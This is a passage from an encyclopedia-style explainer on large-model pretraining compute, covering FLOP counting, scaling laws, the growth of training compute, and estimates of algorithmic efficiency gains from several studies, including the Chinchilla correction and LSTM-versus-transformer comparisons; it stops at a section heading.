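# Compute efficiency and usable compute in the history of large-model pretraining

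## Pretraining and its compute budget

Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Later stages, chiefly reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with a score for each result), turn the pretrained model into a usable assistant. Pretraining takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the total for a run is called its training compute.

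A new training method can reach the same performance with fewer FLOPs, which is a gain in compute efficiency, or it can raise the number of FLOPs that one run can carry out while still improving performance, which is a gain in usable compute. Either gain gives the developer a better model, so you can't tell from the finished model alone which one produced it.

### One training step

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 different tokens, and the training text for a large model now contains trillions of tokens in total.

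The model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Almost all are weights, which multiply the calculation's inputs, and they are arranged in layers, often a hundred or so. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, multiplies the list by its weights, adds up the products and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer predicts the next token by giving a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

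Loss is the average error of those predictions. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Some developers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

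Training repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step uses a batch, a sample of the training text that may contain millions of tokens. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the layers and compare the predictions with the real next tokens to calculate the loss. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first to calculate the gradient, which measures how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. An update rule then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A run over 300 billion tokens in batches of 3 million takes 100,000 such steps.

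### Counting the operations

Training compute depends mainly on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. A layer with m inputs and n outputs has m × n weights. To calculate one output, a chip multiplies each of the m inputs by its weight and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2m FLOPs. All n outputs together take 2mn FLOPs, or two per weight. Over all layers, the forward pass therefore takes about 2N FLOPs per token.

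The backward pass costs twice as much, because every layer has to produce two results. It needs the gradient for its inputs, so that the calculation can continue in the layer before it, and it needs the gradient for its own weights. Each of these again takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass adds 4N FLOPs per token. For D tokens the total is

C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND.

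GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists 3.1 × 10^23 in its database.

The formula leaves out some computation, mostly in the attention mechanism, which compares tokens with one another and needs more computation as passages grow longer. For a model of GPT-3's size and passages of a few thousand tokens, the omitted work amounts to a few per cent. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for any one token, N counts the parameters in use. Under the formula, a developer can use the same compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. The best balance between the two was a finding of 2022, known as the Chinchilla correction.

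### Speed, chips and the links between them

FLOPs are a count of arithmetic operations, and FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is the speed at which they are performed. People often confuse the two because the abbreviations look so alike. Accelerators are chips that reach high speeds by carrying out many thousands of multiplications and additions at once. The usual reference is Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion (roughly 2 × 10^15) FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. At that speed, a single H100 would need five years to perform the arithmetic of GPT-3's training.

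No training run reaches peak speed throughout. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves on useful model computation, and it completes the conversion from speed to amount:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time.

At 40 per cent utilisation, a thousand H100s would perform the computation used to train GPT-3 in four to five days. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, does the same calculation for a much larger cluster. About 200,000 H100s have a combined peak of roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and in three months at 40 per cent utilisation they perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOPs.

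Accelerators spend much of the missing 60 per cent waiting for data. An accelerator can multiply numbers only after they have moved to its arithmetic units from its memory, which holds parameters, gradients and intermediate results. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3's parameters alone, at two bytes each, fill 350 gigabytes, so the model does not fit on one chip even before training adds gradients and other data. Several chips must then share the model and exchange results over links, which are much faster within a server than between servers. Chips that have worked on different parts of a batch also have to combine their gradients over these links before the parameters can be updated. A cluster with fast chips and slow links can therefore spend much of its time moving data between chips.

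### How slowly the loss falls

When researchers train a series of models with growing budgets and plot the loss against training compute, the points lie close to a smooth curve. They call such a regularity a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = E + aC^(-b),

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and E, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the measured points. The second term is a power law, which shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute. E is the irreducible part. Text is not fully predictable, since many sentences could continue in more than one way, and no amount of compute removes that uncertainty. Its size is unknown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, lists this "unknown floor" among the difficulties of using loss as a yardstick, as Mint's *Explained* reports.

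The table uses E = 1.7, a = 900 and b = 0.15. These are round values for illustration, similar in size to those fitted to large language models.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Reducible part, aC^(-b) | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.64 | 2.34 | – |
| 10^22 | 0.45 | 2.15 | 8.0% |
| 10^23 | 0.32 | 2.02 | 6.1% |
| 10^24 | 0.23 | 1.93 | 4.6% |
| 10^25 | 0.16 | 1.86 | 3.4% |
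| 10^26 | 0.11 | 1.81 | 2.5% |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^(-0.15), or 0.71, so halving it takes about a hundredfold increase. Between the first row and the last, compute grows by a factor of 100,000 and the loss falls by less than a quarter. The typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 10 to 16 per cent.

Small decreases in loss can go with large changes in what a model can do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of several of the company's models on its own test text, so the values are not comparable with those in the table. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in written steps, and models below 0.8 have brought major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took eight times the training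 compute of GPT-3.5. The two models probably also differed in method and data, so comparing them does not give the slope of a scaling law. A scaling law describes one training method at different compute budgets, and a new method may have a different curve.

### The growth of training compute since 2012

With returns this small, developers have had to increase compute by very large amounts. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's database.

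| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| Transformer (translation) | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Training compute grew about a billionfold in under thirteen years from AlexNet to xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI's headline estimate for 428 notable models since 2010 is that training compute grew 4.4 times a year, though its underlying regression gives 4.7 times. Individual models vary widely around this trend. Grok 4 used some 50,000 times as much compute as FGN, a weather model that Google DeepMind published a month earlier. Training compute for frontier language models has grown slightly faster, at about five times a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four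 to six.

Grok 4 remains the largest run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that little information on the training of closed models has come out after early 2025, so larger runs may well have taken place since without an estimate. Newer models do not necessarily take more compute, though. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs, according to a statement by Kaplan in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家.

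Most of the growth came from higher spending, and better hardware added to it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, as their owners installed more and better chips. Developers also trained models for longer. The training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs. That source of growth may soon run out, since Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and frontier runs would reach that length around 2027.

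AI data centres have grown too. In September 2024 the largest had the capacity of 100,000 H100s, and up to May 2026 the record doubled roughly every seven months. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it has a capacity of 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, follows with 1.019 million H100-equivalents, and the Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic has 818,000.

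A single run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for three months at 40 per cent utilisation would carry out about 9 × 10^27 FLOPs, eighteen times the figure for Grok 4. But a data centre is not necessarily one training cluster, and companies also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expresses capacity as a number of separate runs per month. To train one model with twenty times GPT-4's compute instead, a developer would have to make all the chips work on the same parameters, keep the calculation stable, and have enough training text.

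Two comparisons with GPT-3 show the two kinds of gain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, although Epoch AI estimates that training it took about the same amount of compute. Researchers express this improvement in performance per FLOP as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the FLOPs that an old one needs for the same performance. GPT-4 took nearly 70 times the compute of GPT-3, and OpenAI had to make thousands of chips train one model for months. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han wrote in September 2026 that the main contribution of model research was probably to make larger amounts of compute usable. Whether they are right depends on whether successive inventions mainly improved performance per FLOP or mainly made it possible to use more FLOPs.

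## Compute efficiency, or equal performance with fewer operations

The compute-equivalent gain has an exact definition. Let L_A(C) be the lowest loss that method A can reach with a budget of C FLOPs. The gain of a newer method A′ over A is the factor f that satisfies

L_A′(C/f) = L_A(C).

A gain of 4 means the new method needs a quarter of the FLOPs to reach the same performance. The comparison is fair only if each method uses its own best settings and its own best balance between parameters and training tokens, because a badly tuned old method makes the gain look larger than it is.

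Effective compute expresses the same gain as a larger budget. It is the number of FLOPs the old method would need to match the new model, which equals f times the FLOPs used to train the new model. On the illustrative curve used earlier, L(C) = 1.7 + 900C^(-0.15), the old method reaches a loss of 1.93 with 10^24 FLOPs. If a new method reaches the same loss with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, its gain f is 4. Training with the new method on the full 10^24 FLOPs then gives an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOPs and lowers the loss to 1.88. This last calculation assumes the gain is the same at both budgets, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes for some important methods.

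In this example, a fourfold saving corresponds to a difference of only 0.04 in loss, so an error of 0.01 in the measured loss would change the calculated gain by about a third.

Forecasters like effective compute because they can estimate its growth by multiplying the growth rates of its parts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses annual growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold increase every year.

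The efficiency gain also depends on how performance is measured. In figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, as reported by IT之家, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. Reinforcement learning can produce such differences because pretraining loss does not reflect it, and it can add a lot to an efficiency gain measured by benchmark scores.

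### Comparing models of different years

One way to estimate the gain is to compare models from many years and measure how much the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Their fixed result was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of photographs. For AlexNet and a series of later networks, most of which they retrained, they calculated training compute by multiplying the FLOPs per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through the set needed to reach that accuracy.

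EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, matched AlexNet's performance after 4 passes over the training data instead of 90, and used half as many FLOPs per image. Together, these savings reduced the compute needed for training 44-fold in seven years, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

The measured efficiency gain over AlexNet depends partly on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the decline in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) during training. This often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold, with no meaningful effect on their final accuracy.

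The choice of performance target matters even more. The gain from a new method looks small if an old method can reach the target with a little extra compute, but the old method may need enormously more compute to reach a harder target. Epoch AI found that this choice can change the estimated pace of progress by about a factor of ten. Its own statistical estimate is that compute efficiency in image recognition doubles every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. This interval includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

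Hernandez and Brown also made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the efficiency of training to AlexNet's level of performance improved 25-fold. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase, which they described as more speculative than the rest of their work.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, turned to language and let a regression do the comparison. They gathered published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts, and fitted a scaling law in which the parameters N and the training tokens D become more productive every year:

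L = E + A/(N_eff)^α + B/(D_eff)^β,

where N_eff = N × e^(α′t), D_eff = D × e^(β′t), and t is the time in years. E, A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β give the benefit of a larger model and of more text. The rates α′ and β′ give the yearly improvement in the use of each. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up to the growth of effective compute.

Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of roughly threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold if extended over 2014 to 2023. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold in that period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues averaged each factor's contribution to the improvement in performance over every possible order of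 adding the factors. More compute, meaning larger models and more text, accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement, and better algorithms for the remaining 5 to 40 per cent.

They call the 22,000 a naive extrapolation. Nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 between two actual models.

### Whitfill's objection

A regression of this kind has to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, which is difficult because later models had both. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula also assigns the same software quality to every developer in a given year, although some are clearly better than others. Developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments, so quality and compute are probably correlated even within one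 year.

The direction of the error depends on the sign of that correlation. A developer with excellent methods may not need a huge dataset to release the best model, and so may use less data. Models trained on little data then have surprisingly low losses, so the regression underestimates the benefit of data and attributes too much of the improvement over the years to software. If instead the companies with the largest datasets have the best engineers, as may be the case, the regression underestimates software progress.

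Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, setting the true rate at 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was -0.5. The exact values depend on how much quality varies between developers, which nobody knows.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed give a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent for data, whereas the regression gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so a first-pass correction would divide it by nine. Because this is an exponential growth rate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13 per cent a year. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the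 scale of the models in their data. Settling the matter requires an experiment, and Whitfill recommends studies in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves.

### Patel and Han's experiment

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran such an experiment and described it on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe (the architecture, update rule and settings) and one public text corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The makers of corpora like UltraFineWeb train a classifier to pick out the text that will help a model most from scrapes of the whole web.

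Patel and Han trained models from scratch at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOPs. At each budget they varied the number of parameters to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), the same batch size and a passage length of 2,048 tokens. For most recipes they tuned the learning rate on a few small models and fitted a formula to the results, but for OLMo-2 they used Ai2's recommended values.

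Losses on different corpora are not comparable, since some text is easier to predict. Patel and Han therefore scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They took the 2019 baseline's score at a given budget and looked for the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or corpus reached it. The ratio of the two budgets is the compute-equivalent gain.

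At 10^19 FLOPs, six years of better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes improved it by a factor of 3.7. The equivalent annual factors are 1.51 for data and 1.24 for model recipes.

When Patel and Han changed both the recipe and the corpus, they measured a joint gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44, so the two kinds of improvement overlap considerably when measured in compute. This is in tension with their conclusion that the gains are mostly independent. They based that conclusion on training all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs, where adding a separate effect for each recipe and each corpus explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The conclusion may hold for benchmark scores, but it does not justify multiplying the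 two compute gains.

Some individual results are odd too. The Pile, a corpus that mixes web pages with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Much of its content has little to do with the questions in OLMES. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it had done better at the smaller ones. Each of the 49 combinations was trained only once, so chance may have affected some scores.

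Patel and Han tuned few settings, and they expect the real uncertainty about the model gains to exceed their error bars. They also note that choosing a different recipe or corpus for each year, or using a benchmark of programming or problem solving, could change the results. They did not test better tokenizers, synthetic data (text that other models have written) or newly collected sources. Their experiment also does not count techniques that make a finished model more efficient to run as gains.

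The main limitation is that the experiments were small. GPT-2 took 190 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest run, and Grok 4 took 50 million times as much. Several features of OLMo-2 are meant to keep large models stable and do little for small ones. Patel and Han therefore think the figure of 3.7 is a poor measure of the value of model research, which they believe has contributed mainly by making more compute usable.

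### How much of the gain comes from data

The idea that better data accounts for most of the progress is older than this experiment. In February 2026, Epoch AI discussed it while comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. A tenfold gain each year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, yet the two architectures are not very different. Epoch AI thinks two explanations both play an important role: some methods save more compute at larger budgets, and training data has improved. It credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of the gain comes from data. Developers once trained on raw web text, but they now process it heavily, add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and spend billions of dollars on data. Epoch AI is not fully convinced, because progress still appears very fast in some studies that try to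 leave out synthetic data.

The 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues cannot confirm or refute this because it cannot distinguish better tokens from an algorithm that learns more from each token. Either can reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce large efficiency gains. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of BERT, an early language model from Google, with 3 per cent of its training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold, not counting the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT would have had nothing to learn from. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of capability but does not increase the effective compute available to the best model.

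Patel and Han's result is the most direct evidence for Millidge's view, at least for small models and filtered web text. They doubt that it carries over to large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost anything, whereas in a small model poor text crowds out good text. Strict filtering also leaves fewer tokens, so a developer with a large budget would have to train on the same text dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger corpus of lower average quality. If they are right, the factor of 12.0 would shrink at larger budgets while the factor of 3.7 would grow.

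### Recent estimates of the yearly rate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid the main weakness of the earlier regression. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. In three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, the score rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The scores of leading models also rose by 0.297 a year beyond what compute explained. Together, these figures imply a gain in compute efficiency of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, a year.

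The estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on the model family. It is fourfold with LLaMA 2 and twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50 times.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much higher rate, 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. The estimate includes gains from later stages of training and from any distillation developers used. It relies on so few models that a single one can affect it. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one participant traced a marked change in the result to Grok 3 alone.

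| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025, later training stages included | 16–60 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, best guess | 10 | 2–50 |
| Patel and Han, September 2026 | Pretraining with up to 10^19 FLOPs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

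The ranges are of different kinds. The first is Epoch AI's 95 per cent interval after a data update, and it is much wider than the original interval. The ranges for MIRI and for Epoch AI's best guess are 80 per cent intervals based partly on judgement. Patel and Han's narrow range covers the noise in their small experiment but not the uncertainty about larger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviewed the available estimates in October and found that they differ by an order of magnitude.

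Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent improvement in capabilities came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. The estimate describes growth in capability scores on tasks that a computer can grade. Converting it into a compute-equivalent gain would require knowing how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same scores.

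### What the FLOP count leaves out

A compute-equivalent gain compares numbers of operations, not the time they take. If engineers raise utilisation from 20 to 40 per cent, a training run finishes in half the time with the same FLOPs and the same loss, so the gain is exactly 1. Hernandez and Brown therefore excluded better use of the chips, faster low-level code and less precise number formats from their 44-fold figure.

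The dollar cost of training can fall much faster than the FLOPs required. Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold saving in the FLOPs needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier than AlexNet. Entrants in DAWNBench, a public contest, cut the cost of training to the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and better utilisation all contributed to this fall in cost.

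The definition also leaves out memory. Two methods that reach the same loss with the same number of FLOPs count as equally efficient, even if a developer can use only one of them because the other needs more memory than the available chips have.

The count also excludes failed attempts and covers only the final, successful run, so a method that trains reliably under many different settings may save a developer dozens of trial runs without changing f. In the extreme case, the old method does not train at all. Hernandez and Brown tried to train ShuffleNet, one of the efficient image classifiers in their comparison, without batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers passing between layers within a steady range, and the network learned nothing. They suspected that carefully chosen starting values might have helped, but for the network as they ran it, no budget C satisfies the equation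 that defines f.

An old method that works at small budgets may not work at the budget the comparison requires. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. If methods improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, a 2014 method would have needed about 4.6 × 10^29 FLOPs to match it, or about 900 times as many as Grok 4 took. Nobody has trained a model with that much compute, and a regression on much smaller models cannot show whether a 2014 network would have kept improving up to that scale.

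## Efficiency gains that grow with the compute budget

An estimate such as "22,000-fold" expresses the compute-equivalent gain as a single number, which implies that a new method saves the same share of FLOPs in small and large runs. This is true of methods with scale-invariant gains, but other methods save a far larger share in large runs. Their gains are scale-dependent, so the factor f becomes a function f(C) of the old method's budget C. Scale-dependent gains could explain why measured progress is modest in experiments on small models but enormous in regressions over many years of larger models.

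### From two curves to one function

Suppose both methods follow power laws with the same irreducible loss E:

L_old(C) = E + aC^(-α)

L_new(C) = E + a′C^(-α′)

The losses are equal when the reducible parts are equal. Setting aC^(-α) equal to a′(C/f)^(-α′) and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. The reducible losses are then two parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If α′ is larger than α, the new method's line is steeper and the gap widens as compute grows.

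*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues) fits two such lines. The old method is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. It was a standard design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. The fitted constants are a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and a′ = 86.2 and α′ = 0.093 for a modern transformer. The power of C in the formula is therefore 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the gain by 1.9.

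| LSTM budget (FLOPs) | Gain f | Transformer budget for the same loss (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 10^17 | 14 | 7.4 × 10^15 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 3.9 × 10^16 |
| 10^20 | 94 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| 10^23 | 650 | 1.6 × 10^20 |

Unlike a constant gain, a gain that grows with compute depends on whether C is the old method's budget or the new one's. A transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10^20 FLOPs using 94 times less compute, but an LSTM would need about 540 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10^20 FLOPs. If the two curves are extrapolated to smaller budgets, they cross near 10^13 FLOPs, below which the LSTM would be more efficient.

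### LSTMs against transformers

The experiments behind these curves were small. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, all on the same web text with the same tokenizer. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, which are older Nvidia chips.

At a loss of 5.3, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a loss of 4.4, it was 29 times as efficient. (The rounded constants above give about 7 and 25, because a small change in an exponent has a large effect on the result.)

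Later changes to the transformer did much less. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reverting four components to older versions: the activation function inside each layer, the encoding of token order, the normalisation step and the schedule for lowering the learning rate. They also tested improvements one at a time on a model of 3.6 million parameters. A newer encoding of token order, for example, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. The 1.33 figure comes from fitted lines, and individual training curves give 2.7 instead.

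Gundlach and colleagues compare the discrepancy to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The old engine would probably run worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so this test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The four changes also barely affected the slope. The retro transformer has an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one. Even if that difference is real, it would only double the gain between 10^16 and 10^23 FLOPs.

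To compare these results with the 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute budgets of 2023, which they took from the trend for notable models. They estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Moving from the LSTM to an early transformer contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction, a better balance between parameters and training text, contributes 3.7. All other changes together contribute about 2.6, mostly through a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models that they took from the literature. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues measured each one's share of the total by its logarithm. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 per cent.

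These figures come from the paper's November 2026 version. Many commentaries on the paper rely on different figures from earlier versions.

| Quantity | Earlier versions | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Gain over the LSTM at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| Gain from the transformer at 2017 budgets | 91 | 77 |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
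| Share of the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The summary of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives the earlier figure of 6,930. Readers will probably see another figure from the earlier versions most often, the total of 21,400 for 2025. The two large changes account for nearly the same share of the total as before, but the total has halved, so the estimate by Ho and colleagues is now about 6.5 times as large, rather than 3.2 times. Better data and better tokenizers, which the experiments did not cover, may explain part of the difference.

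### The Chinchilla correction

A gain can also depend on scale when the model and the training algorithm stay the same. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow roughly in step, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Later work traced the error in the 2020 rule to the small size of the models, a parameter count that left out the vocabulary table, and a warm-up phase of the same length for every run.

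Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the error from Hoffmann's scaling law,

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

They put the number of parameters N and tokens D that the 2020 rule prescribes for a budget into their formulas, then calculated how much compute the best balance of N and D would need to reach the same loss. The formulas give the following values.

| Budget (FLOPs) | 2020 rule | Best balance under Hoffmann's law | Gain |
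|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.27 billion parameters, 6 billion tokens | 0.23 billion parameters, 7 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 1,200 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4,000 billion tokens | 18 |

The two rules nearly agree at 10^19 FLOPs, so the correction saves almost no compute there, but at 10^24 FLOPs the 2020 rule gives a model that is much too large and is trained on far too little text.

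The exponents 0.34 and 0.28 are the same in both columns. Under the 2020 rule, the reducible loss is the sum of a parameter term that falls as C^(-0.25) and a data term that falls only as C^(-0.076). Both terms matter in small runs, but the data term dominates as runs get larger, so the correction does not replace one power law with a steeper one. The best balance makes both terms fall as C^(-0.15).

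The calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule exactly, but OpenAI did not do so for GPT-3. At GPT-3's budget, the rule would have called for about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and the correction would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 11. For the 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used, Hoffmann's law gives a factor of about 3. The correction therefore probably saved less compute than calculated, at least for GPT-3.

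Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that nobody corrected the rule before 2022 because the error mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs with different balances.

### The choice of starting point

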